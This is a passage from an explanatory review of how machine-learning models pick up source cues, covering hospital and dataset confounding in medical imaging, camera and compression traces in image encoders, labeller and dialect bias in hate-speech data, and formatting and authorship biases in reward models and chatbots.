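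The University of Chicago was the only site whose breast cancer patients were mostly of African ancestry. Networks trained with ordinary cross-validation misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry more often than networks that had not seen Chicago's slides did. The test included only three of these European-ancestry patients, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure the size of the effect. It also shows that when a network relies on the hospital, the errors fall on patients who are unlike the others there.

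### COVID-19 and the perfect shortcut

At Mount Sinai and NIH, the hospital was a strong but imperfect clue to pneumonia. In the first year of the pandemic, many researchers trained networks on data in which the source of an X-ray perfectly predicted whether the patient had COVID-19. X-rays of patients with the disease were scarce, so the researchers took them from one collection and X-rays of other patients from older ones. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers who examined the results, calls this "worst-case confounding".

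The formula for the ideal prediction shows why it is the worst case. If every image from collection A shows COVID-19 and no image from collection B does, P(*Y* | *X*, *S*) is 1 for A and 0 for B, whatever the lungs look like. The formula then reduces to

P(COVID-19 | *X*) = P(*S* = A | *X*).

The best possible diagnosis is the probability that the X-ray belongs to collection A, so a network that recognises the collection perfectly can't improve its diagnosis by learning to recognise the disease.

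In April 2020, Maguolo and Nanni warned in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* that classifiers could rely on where an X-ray came from. They covered the middle of each X-ray with a black square that hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four public collections the image came from. Its AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections and at least 0.99 for most of them. They also trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 images from those in two of the other collections, then tested them with the third collection as the negatives. The AUC was 0.68, 0.62 or about 0.4, depending on which collection was left out of training. The lowest figure was for the children's X-rays, which looked unlike any of the negative images used in training.

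In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the obvious cues by using high-quality originals and cropping each X-ray to the area around the lungs, which took away most of the letters, dates and arrows at the edges. In one experiment, the COVID-19 cases came from a German hospital and the cases of other pneumonia from NIH. The network's AUC was 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from others. In another experiment, both groups came from the same regional health system in Spain, and the same team had processed them. The AUC was 0.96 on new images from that system and 0.63 on images from other sources, so a more uniform source reduced the problem but did not remove it.

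An AUC of 1.00 should have been a warning, since radiologists can't reliably diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone. High scores were common in the literature. Ben Ahmed and colleagues list 15 earlier papers, and only one of them included a test of its network on a source absent from the training data.

They also tried to adapt the network from the German experiment by training it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from a Californian collection. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the Spanish images and from 12% to 94% on the Californian ones. They hoped this had taught the network to ignore the source, but their attempt to see which parts of the images it used was inconclusive. As with the old images, each diagnosis came from a single source, so the network could equally well have learned to identify the two new sources.

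In the best-known study of the problem, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt the kind of network that the earlier papers had used. Because chance in training can lead similar networks to different solutions, they examined hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. Their department at the University of Washington, the Allen School (2021), reports that performance fell by half on X-rays from outside the training sources. Using methods that highlight or alter the parts of an image that affect the output, the researchers found that the networks responded to text markers and the patient's position. Networks trained on images from a single region did no better on outside data.

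Research since the pandemic still finds a drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar sources. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on four large public collections in turn. A separate classifier could tell the collections apart almost perfectly. One network trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital had an average AUC of 0.873 on X-rays from that hospital, 0.516 on X-rays from Stanford and 0.841 on X-rays from Spain. But the collections also differ in their patients and in how software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so a drop like this can't be attributed to source cues alone. The size of the drop also depends heavily on where the network is tested, as the small drop on the Spanish X-rays shows.

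### Is the hospital a legitimate clue?

As the example of hospitals A and B showed, a model that takes the hospital into account gives more accurate probabilities at the hospitals that supplied its training data, so it isn't obvious why it shouldn't. DeGrave himself told the Allen School that when a network infers a patient's age and from it a higher risk of COVID-19, the shortcut "is not wrong per se".

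A clue that is the same for every patient in a hospital can't help doctors there decide whom to examine first, which is why pooling the data barely improved the pneumonia network's performance within either hospital system. Knowing which hospital a patient is in indicates how common pneumonia is there, but the doctor usually knows that already and wants the X-ray to add information about the particular patient.

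It is also unclear how much of the difference between Mount Sinai and NIH came from the patients. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were of people too ill to walk to the radiology department, so we would expect more pneumonia there. But the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, while the labels at the other two hospitals were stricter. A network that raises its estimate for Mount Sinai is therefore partly predicting how the X-rays were labelled. The experiment with five sets of patients can't separate the effect of illness from the effect of labelling, because it varied how often the label occurred at each hospital. It shows that networks exploit such a difference, but not whether the difference is medically real.

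Matching has a similar limit, because it can show where a model's score comes from but not whether the model should use that information. Some of the variables that Badgeley and colleagues matched on, such as age and a recent fall, are good reasons to suspect a fracture. They argue that whether a model should use such information depends on how people use the model. The information helps a program that makes the diagnosis by itself, but a program that uses it to advise a radiologist can mislead, because the radiologist also has the patient's history and may count it twice.

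Suppose that 3% of patients have a fracture and that a recent fall triples the odds. A patient who has fallen then has an 8.5% probability of a fracture. If the model has already inferred the fall from the X-ray and tripled the odds, and the radiologist triples them again, the estimate rises to 22% because the fall is counted twice.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, better than the 0.79 from the details alone but worse than the 0.86 from a model trained on both together. So in their data, double counting lost some of the image's predictive value, but not all of it.

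For tumour slides, the case for using the hospital is weaker. These models are meant to detect a tumour's biology, which doesn't depend on how strongly a laboratory dyes its slides. But site-preserving cross-validation can be too strict. If a real link between tissue and disease occurs at only one hospital, a network can't learn it while that hospital is in the test fold, and Howard and colleagues warn that the method may hide true biology. A fall in the AUC shows that a prediction doesn't carry over to other hospitals, but finding out why takes separate investigation.

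The argument that an image's source is legitimate evidence of disease risk is weakest for the COVID-19 collections. Prevalence was 100% in one source and 0% in the other only because researchers had assembled the collections that way. In medical practice, a patient's risk doesn't depend on which public dataset their X-ray would have joined.

Testing at unfamiliar hospitals can also pass a model that uses the wrong evidence. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest to drain the air, and many X-rays labelled as collapsed lungs in the NIH collection show the tube. Hospitals everywhere use such tubes. As Zech and colleagues point out, a network that has learned to look for the tube could do well wherever it is tested and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and doesn't have a tube yet.

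## Do newer, larger image models still encode the source?

Nearly all the newer, larger image models that researchers have tested still encode the source, though some do so much less than others. The networks in the hospital studies were small, and each learned from only a few collections. Developers now usually start from an *encoder*, a large network already trained on millions or billions of images that turns any picture into an embedding. Greater size and more varied training data seem to weaken the traces of the source in some cases, but not reliably.

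### Name that dataset

In 2011, Torralba and Efros showed that a classifier could beat chance at naming which of 12 well-known datasets a picture came from. Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test on three of them: YFCC, a set of photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from across the web. After training on a million images from each, the network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

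Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible ways to choose three collections out of six. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4% on the original three. Another network was trained on the pooled images without collection labels, and a linear classifier could still identify an image's collection from that network's embeddings 78% of the time.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that such networks mostly detect image size. The collections contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size. They tested this in three ways:

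- They gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp.
- They shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224, which disturbs the traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.
- They shrank each image, enlarged it again, and trained networks only on the difference between the result and the original. Accuracy rose to 88–89%, although the difference still contains outlines and fine texture from the picture.

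Image size probably explains much of the 84.7%. It is less clear how much the collections differ in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou clustered the images into three groups using embeddings from DINOv2, an encoder that learned to ignore changes of size and colour. They found that the groups matched the collections for only 46.95% of images and concluded that the content differs little. But clustering finds the largest differences among the embeddings, perhaps between indoor and outdoor scenes, and can miss a smaller difference that separates the collections. A linear classifier trained to identify the collection from the same embeddings was right 66.9% of the time.

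This dispute matters less here than it does to people who want to know whether their dataset represents the visual world, because a trace of the original image size is also a source cue.

### Traces of the camera

Ramos and colleagues tested their 47 encoders for each of these traces separately. Linear classifiers trained on the best encoders' embeddings correctly identified the settings for compression (six options), sharpening (three) and resizing (three) more than 80% of the time.

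The make of the camera is harder to test, because the subject of a photograph can hint at it. People who photograph birds, for example, may prefer certain cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, made sure that no photographer had pictures in both the training set and the test set, and covered the middle 95% of every image. The encoders could not recognise the subject from the border that remained. With nine manufacturers to choose from, guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifiers were right more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained on captioned images, and more than 30% for some.

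To find out whether the traces also affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which gives a picture the most common label among the labelled pictures closest to it in the embedding. They did a matched swap on the labelled pictures. Suppose the test picture is a robin. In one version, they gave the labelled robins the same compression as the test picture and the other labelled pictures a different one. In the other version, they switched the two compressions.

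For the most affected encoders, recognition improved when the test picture shared a setting with labelled pictures of the same class, and worsened when it shared one with pictures of other classes. Compression mattered most, followed by sharpening and resizing. An ordinary robustness test would have missed this, because accuracy usually fell only slightly when all the labelled pictures had one setting and the test picture had another. The trace was harmful when it was tied to the label, as the hospital was tied to pneumonia.

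This is an extreme case, because no real collection compresses its robins differently from everything else. In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then had the encoders find the matching photograph in a pool of others. Some encoders were almost perfect when the other photographs came from a different type of camera than the query, but their success rate could fall below 85% when those photographs came from the same type.

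*Contrastive vision-language models*, such as OpenAI's CLIP, were the most affected encoders. They learn from captioned images to place each picture's embedding near that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Self-supervised encoders like DINOv2, which learn from images without labels, were affected least. They are trained to give the same embedding to a picture and to cropped, recoloured or blurred copies of it, so traces that these changes destroy are of little use. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with and without colour changes and blurring, and found that adding them greatly reduced both the traces of processing and their effect on recognition. That can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another vision-language model, retains less information about compression even though its training doesn't include such heavy alterations.

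### More data can strengthen the link

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked why encoders learn these traces. In a large web collection, they found that pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. An encoder can therefore use traces of the lens as a shortcut for predicting the caption.

They tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by assigning each of its 1,000 categories one of 22 compression settings and varying the share of pictures that used their category's setting. When compression and category were unrelated, a probe could barely recover the compression setting from the network's embeddings. As the link grew stronger, the probe did better and compression interfered more with recognition. The embeddings also contained more information about resizing and camera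 make, although the researchers had not tied either to the categories. The network had apparently become sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that more data will solve the problem. ImageNet has one version with over a million images and another with about 14 million. Compression is slightly more closely linked to category in the larger version (0.067 against 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), and encoders trained on it were consistently more sensitive to the traces. The larger version also has more categories, and the training methods differed a little, so the difference in sensitivity may have other causes. But the result is consistent with the experiment in which only the strength of the link changed.

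### Foundation models for tissue slides

Developers now train large medical encoders, called *foundation models*, on huge collections of medical images, and others adapt them to particular diagnoses. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) found that a linear classifier could tell from embeddings which of 15 manufacturers had made an X-ray scanner, with 85.7% accuracy. The most detailed work is on tumour slides, which carry the laboratory signatures that Howard and colleagues studied.

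de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 tiles, small squares cut from slides. The tiles covered five types of cancer and came from five medical centres. A linear classifier on the embeddings named the centre correctly for 93% to 99% of tiles and the type of cancer for only 69% to 83%. Part of the difference may be due to tiles with too little in them to show which organ they came from.

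To compare the models, de Jong and colleagues introduced the *robustness index*. For each tile *i*, they found its *k* = 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding. With *y* for the type of cancer and *c* for the centre, the index is

*R* = Σᵢ Σⱼ **1**(*y*ⱼ = *y*ᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ **1**(*c*ⱼ = *c*ᵢ),

where *j* runs over the neighbours of tile *i*, and **1**(...) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The top counts neighbours with the same cancer and the bottom counts neighbours from the same centre. An index above 1 means that cancer shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does.

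Take a single tile with five neighbours:

| Neighbours | Same cancer? | Same centre? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes |

Three neighbours share the tile's cancer and four share its centre, so the index is 3/4 = 0.75. The model Phikon-v2 scored about the same, 0.74. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2.

A later benchmark, PathoROB, covers 20 models and tissue from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose members helped build the benchmark, reports that the hospital a sample came from could be identified from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

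It would be a mistake to set these scores beside the earlier ones, because PathoROB changed the formula. It ignores neighbours that share both the cancer and the centre, since they could be close for either reason, and neighbours that share neither. If SO is the number with the same cancer from another centre, and OS the number with another cancer from the same centre, the new index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS).

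For the tile in the example, this gives 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33 instead of 0.75. The new scale runs from 0 to 1, and its break-even point of 0.5 corresponds to 1 on the old scale for the same set of neighbours. PathoROB's best score of 0.877 is therefore a better result than the 0.93 that some models got on the old scale, because 0.877 is above break-even and 0.93 is below it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training brings models towards 0.9 on the new scale.

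### Good averages, bad tiles

Both versions of the index give one number for a whole model. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens wanted a number for every tile (*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, 2026). PathoROB's index can't provide this because many tiles have no informative neighbours. On Camelyon, a set of 20,400 lymph node tiles from two hospitals, only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed to the score, depending on the model.

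Grisi and colleagues instead search outwards from each tile until they have found five neighbours of each informative kind. Let *a* be the average distance to the five nearest tiles with a different diagnosis from the same hospital, and *b* the average distance to the five nearest with the same diagnosis from another hospital. The tile's margin is

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A positive margin means that tiles with the same disease are closer than tiles from the same hospital, and a negative margin means the opposite.

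On Camelyon, 13 of the 20 models had a positive median margin, so for those models the disease mattered more than the hospital on a typical tile. Virchow2 tied for the highest median, at 0.20, yet 12.9% of its tiles had a margin of zero or less. That share ranged from 9.2% for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% for Hibou-L. Most models did better on two other sets of slides, but the worst tenth of tiles still had a negative average margin for every model. A hospital that chose a model by its average score could easily miss these low-margin tiles.

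### From traces to errors

A disease classifier built on an encoder might ignore the hospital even if the embedding reveals it. To test this, de Jong and colleagues took the tiles that a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong and checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They used two cancers with tiles from all five centres, so by chance one in five of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the tile. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

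That ties the errors to the source, but a nearest-neighbour classifier must use the distances as they are, while a trained one can learn to give the hospital less weight. Grisi and colleagues therefore repeated a PathoROB test with trained linear classifiers. The hospital and the diagnosis were unrelated in the first training set and more closely linked in each later one, until the hospital determined the diagnosis. The number of tiles and the shares of each diagnosis and hospital stayed the same. They then tested the classifiers on tiles where the link did not hold.

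Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.88 to 0.93 on the three sets of slides and 0.64 to 0.85 on tiles from unfamiliar hospitals. Because only the link between hospital and diagnosis changed, the losses on familiar hospitals are good evidence that the classifiers relied on the hospital. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently classified a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

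But models whose embeddings reveal the source more clearly do not always make more errors. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate slides from one hospital, treating each slide as a source. The slide was easiest to identify from HistoEncoder's embeddings (90.3% accuracy), yet HistoEncoder also graded tissue from unfamiliar slides most accurately (59.7%). The slide was harder to identify from Virchow2's embeddings (81.0%), but Virchow2 tied for the lowest grading accuracy on unfamiliar slides (47.2%). Nine slides is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to choose a model solely because the source is harder to identify from its embeddings.

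### Do size and variety help?

On PathoROB, models with more training data tended to be more robust. Ebbert and Della Corte report a correlation of 0.692, and BIFOLD says that larger models trained on more diverse data were among the best. Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, had a robustness index of 1.2, compared with 0.93 for its predecessor Virchow, which was trained on 1.5 million.

The results of Grisi and colleagues include many exceptions. CONCH, which was trained on about 21,000 slides and their descriptions, had the same median margin as Virchow2. Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides and came last, well behind the smaller Hibou-B. H0-mini, which has 86 million weights and was trained to imitate a model with 1.1 billion, had a median margin of 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the larger model. A version of DINOv2 trained only on everyday photographs had a higher median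 margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it was worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

The effect of variety in the training data is just as hard to isolate. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo, 2025) points out that 85% of Virchow2's training slides came from a single institution, so a broad mix of hospitals is unlikely to explain its robustness. The study compared eight models on skin tumours from two Spanish hospitals and found that models whose embeddings grouped less by hospital tended to give better diagnoses. CONCH and KEEP, two of the models with the least grouping, were trained on images paired with text, but so was PLIP, which had the most grouping and whose images and captions came from Twitter.

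Training with text is thus associated with strong source traces in everyday photographs but, in some models, with weak ones in tissue slides. Stojnić and colleagues' explanation may cover both results, since the effect should depend on whether the text is correlated with the traces. Captions that describe a disease should teach a model little about the scanner unless the disease and the scanner are correlated. This explanation is still a guess for tissue slides.

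*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) compares pathology models with general-purpose language models that accept images. Each model was given a tile and had to choose the more similar of two others: one with the same tissue from a different slide, or one with different tissue from the same slide. On one set of breast cancer slides, five pathology models chose correctly 19% to 23% of the time, so they favoured the same slide about four times in five. Six language models chose correctly 35% to 46% of the time, still below the 50% expected by chance. The language models also had an advantage, because their prompt told them to ignore staining and the pathology models could not be given such an instruction. More training data did not fix the pathology models' preference for the same slide, which Zhang and colleagues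 attribute to what these models are trained to do.

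## Do text models learn who wrote or labelled their training data?

Text models can learn to recognise who wrote their training examples, and they pick up the habits of the people who labelled them. In these datasets, the equivalent of the hospital is often a crowd worker (someone researchers hire online to write or label examples) and increasingly another language model.

### A few prolific workers

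Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets used to test language understanding. For MNLI, a worker read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model had to classify the relationship. For OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions based on a scientific fact, and for CommonsenseQA they wrote questions about everyday knowledge.

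A handful of people wrote much of this material. Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each dataset twice, once with the text alone and once with the worker's ID in front of every example:

| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Written by the top five | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
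| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, but the other two gains are statistically significant. An ID contains no information about science or logic, so it can only help if workers differ in how their wording relates to the right answer. For example, one worker might tend to make the right answer the longest.

A model normally isn't given worker IDs, so it would have to recognise the worker from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to do this for the five most prolific workers in each dataset. They scored it with F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a worker's examples and rarely attributes other people's examples to that worker (1.0 is perfect). The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and below 0.5 on MNLI. On OpenBookQA, the classifier scored 0.8 for the most prolific worker, who wrote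 24% of the questions.

To test whether this affects accuracy, the researchers held out all the examples by small groups of workers and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points. The largest fall was measured on only about 44 questions, but accuracy fell for all five groups. On the other two datasets, it fell for some groups and rose for others.

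Lower accuracy on unseen workers could mean that those workers write harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific worker at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that worker's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the questions were just hard, training on a few of them should hardly help with the rest. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five workers, so difficulty can't be the main explanation. The model may have learned subject matter as well as style from the added examples, since a worker who wrote several questions about magnets would produce the same rise.

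On MNLI, the added examples made little difference. Geva and colleagues suggest this is because MNLI is far larger and its workers shared the writing more evenly. Including the worker's ID did help, so workers' habits carried some information about the label, but the model didn't need training examples from a particular worker to do well on that worker's other examples. These results are from 2019 and a small model, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

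### Labels depend on the labeller

Workers can leave a trace in a dataset just by labelling its text. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how each person would label a text, using eight datasets where people disagreed about qualities such as humour or hate speech. Representing each labeller with a learned list of numbers raised one model's accuracy on emotion labels from 63.0% to 70.0%. Adding the worker's ID to the text, which had helped in the 2019 study, lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 60.9%, so the result also depends on how the model is given the source.

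Dataset builders usually keep only the average or majority label for each text. A model trained on these labels then learns the majority's habits as if they were facts about the text. This is especially harmful when labellers react differently to different groups of writers.

### Dialect and hate speech

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English used by many African Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) took two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35).

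Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier classified 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. For "abusive" in the second collection, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. The second classifier also made the opposite error, classifying as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that workers had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

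The first classifier's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), presumably because most of the AAE tweets in that collection were labelled "offensive". A developer who compared only the accuracies would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

All of these error rates are measured against the workers' labels. To test those labels, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 of the tweets and told some of the workers each tweet's likely dialect. With that information, the average rating of whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the tweets were the same, part of the association came from the labellers. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but even then the labels depended on more than the text.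 This is worse than the hospital problem in one respect, because similar workers would label new tweets with the same bias, and a classifier that had learned the bias would score well on them.

The choice of tweets may have added to the problem. The researchers who built the first collection started by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, and some such terms are harmless when AAE speakers use them with each other. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn and amplify a link between AAE and abuse even when every label is correct.

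Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber later found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019). *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) explained some of the bias. It found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist, while the raters' own race made no difference. The same people were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of the field.

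Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, found that correcting the labels reduced the bias more than special training methods did, which also suggests that the labels caused much of it. The bias has persisted since these studies. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, reports that a widely used toxicity model scores AAE text as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. We can't infer from this ratio of average scores how often the model would flag an innocent post.

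The evidence on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used fixed rules to translate questions and answers into AAE and gave both versions to 17 reward models. The models' agreement with the preferred answers was 4 points lower on average for AAE, and every model scored the translated answers lower than the originals. But on 2,365 real AAE texts paired with human translations into mainstream English, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher and two showed no detectable difference. Some of the penalty in the first test may therefore have been for awkward machine translation. The second test is also limited, because the models scored the texts without an accompanying question.

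### Bold text, lists and emojis

Reward models also learn people's taste in formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 decisions by users of Compar:IA, a French website for comparing chatbots. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for the model that wrote it and other formatting. The increase was 6.6% for lists and 3.5% for emojis.

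Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured what models make of such features with matched pairs. For each feature, they took 200 answers that contained it and removed it, leaving the rest of the answer alone. A model that ignores formatting should prefer the original about 50% of the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo, a chatbot acting as judge, and four openly available preference models:

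| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

The models rely on formatting, but they don't all favour the same formats. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove other biases, and its preference for lists grew during that training.

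High percentages like these don't prove that a model exaggerates what people want. A reward model usually learns scores *r* that fit

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of the data used to train several reward models. When only one of two answers had list-like structure, people chose the structured one 65.5% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, the formula would give structure a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. A reward model that had learned exactly this bonus would add it to every structured answer, and so score the structured answer higher in 100% of otherwise equal pairs.

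The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the answer structured as a list in 89.5% of matched pairs. When people judged a sample of these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15%. For jargon and for vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. The evidence that reward models misrepresent people's preferences is therefore much stronger for jargon than for lists.

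Even an accurate bonus can produce a strong habit when developers train a chatbot on it. Under the idealised formula from the discussion of sycophancy, with β = 4 and a bonus of 0.64, training would raise a chatbot's use of lists from 50% of its answers to 93%. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of increase in real training. They also found that adding examples that favoured lists, equal to just 0.7% of the training data, raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%.

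The strength of a preference in the labels doesn't determine which habits training will strengthen. In the data used by *BA-DPO* (2026), people favoured longer answers about 73% of the time, and formatted answers about as often. Training a chatbot on these choices made its answers 96 tokens longer but barely changed how often it used formatting. When the researchers applied a standard correction for length at its published strength, the answers became short and the formatting increased.

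Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct answers to school maths problems, each in a concise version and one padded to nearly three times the length. An older model scored the padded versions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, penalised length so much that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

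The benchmark RM-Bench tests whether reward models favour style over correctness. It contains each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). The hard part always gives the wrong answer the more elaborate style. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran five open reward models on it. On average they chose the correct answer 52.5% of the time, little better than guessing, and the best reached 60.0%. None of the five has more than about 8 billion weights, so larger private reward models may do better.

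### Which model wrote the text?

Formatting can also reveal the source of an answer, because chatbots format their answers differently. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all the words with "xxx" and kept only the formatting, a classifier was still right 73.1% of the time.

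They then altered the answers in other ways to see where else the traces lie:

- With the words in random order, accuracy was 88.9%, so much of the signal is in which words a chatbot uses. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", Claude "according to" and "based on".
- After another model had paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese, accuracy was still above 91%. Some of the signal must therefore be in what the answers cover.
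- After another model had summarised them, accuracy fell to 58.1%.

Models of the same family are harder to tell apart. For four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing.

Developers now commonly train language models on text that other models wrote, and a model's recognisable style comes largely from whoever wrote the last text it learned from. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling those two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

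Those experiments measure decodability. Fein and colleagues looked for signs that reward models also respond to the model behind a text. For each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, they calculated

Δ*s*ₘ(*x*, *y*) = *s*ₘ(*y* | *x*) − median of *s*ₚ(*y* | *x*) over the other models *p*,

where *s*ₘ is the average log-probability per byte that language model *m* gives the answer. A high value means that the answer is more typical of *m* than of the others. Across 4,800 answers and ten language models, the correlation between this value and the reward had an average size of about 0.1, and for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. That is weak evidence of reliance, because a language model whose typical answers really are better would produce a positive correlation too.

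*PRIMEAPE* (2026) addresses this objection by using human judgements as a baseline. It has language models judge other models' answers and measures how much more each judge favours a related model than people do. It then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. Most judges favoured related models on most criteria. They may not have recognised the author, because related models often learn from similar data and could share a preference for the same style.

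## What can a language model tell about the person asking?

By late 2026, the best language models could often name the writer of a single text if that person had published a lot online. Models can estimate other people's traits, such as age, gender and education, from a few messages, but many of these guesses are wrong. *User awareness* is a language model's capacity to infer who is asking and to use that inference. The evidence that models can make such inferences is much stronger than the evidence about how often the inferences change ordinary answers.

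### How identity reaches the model

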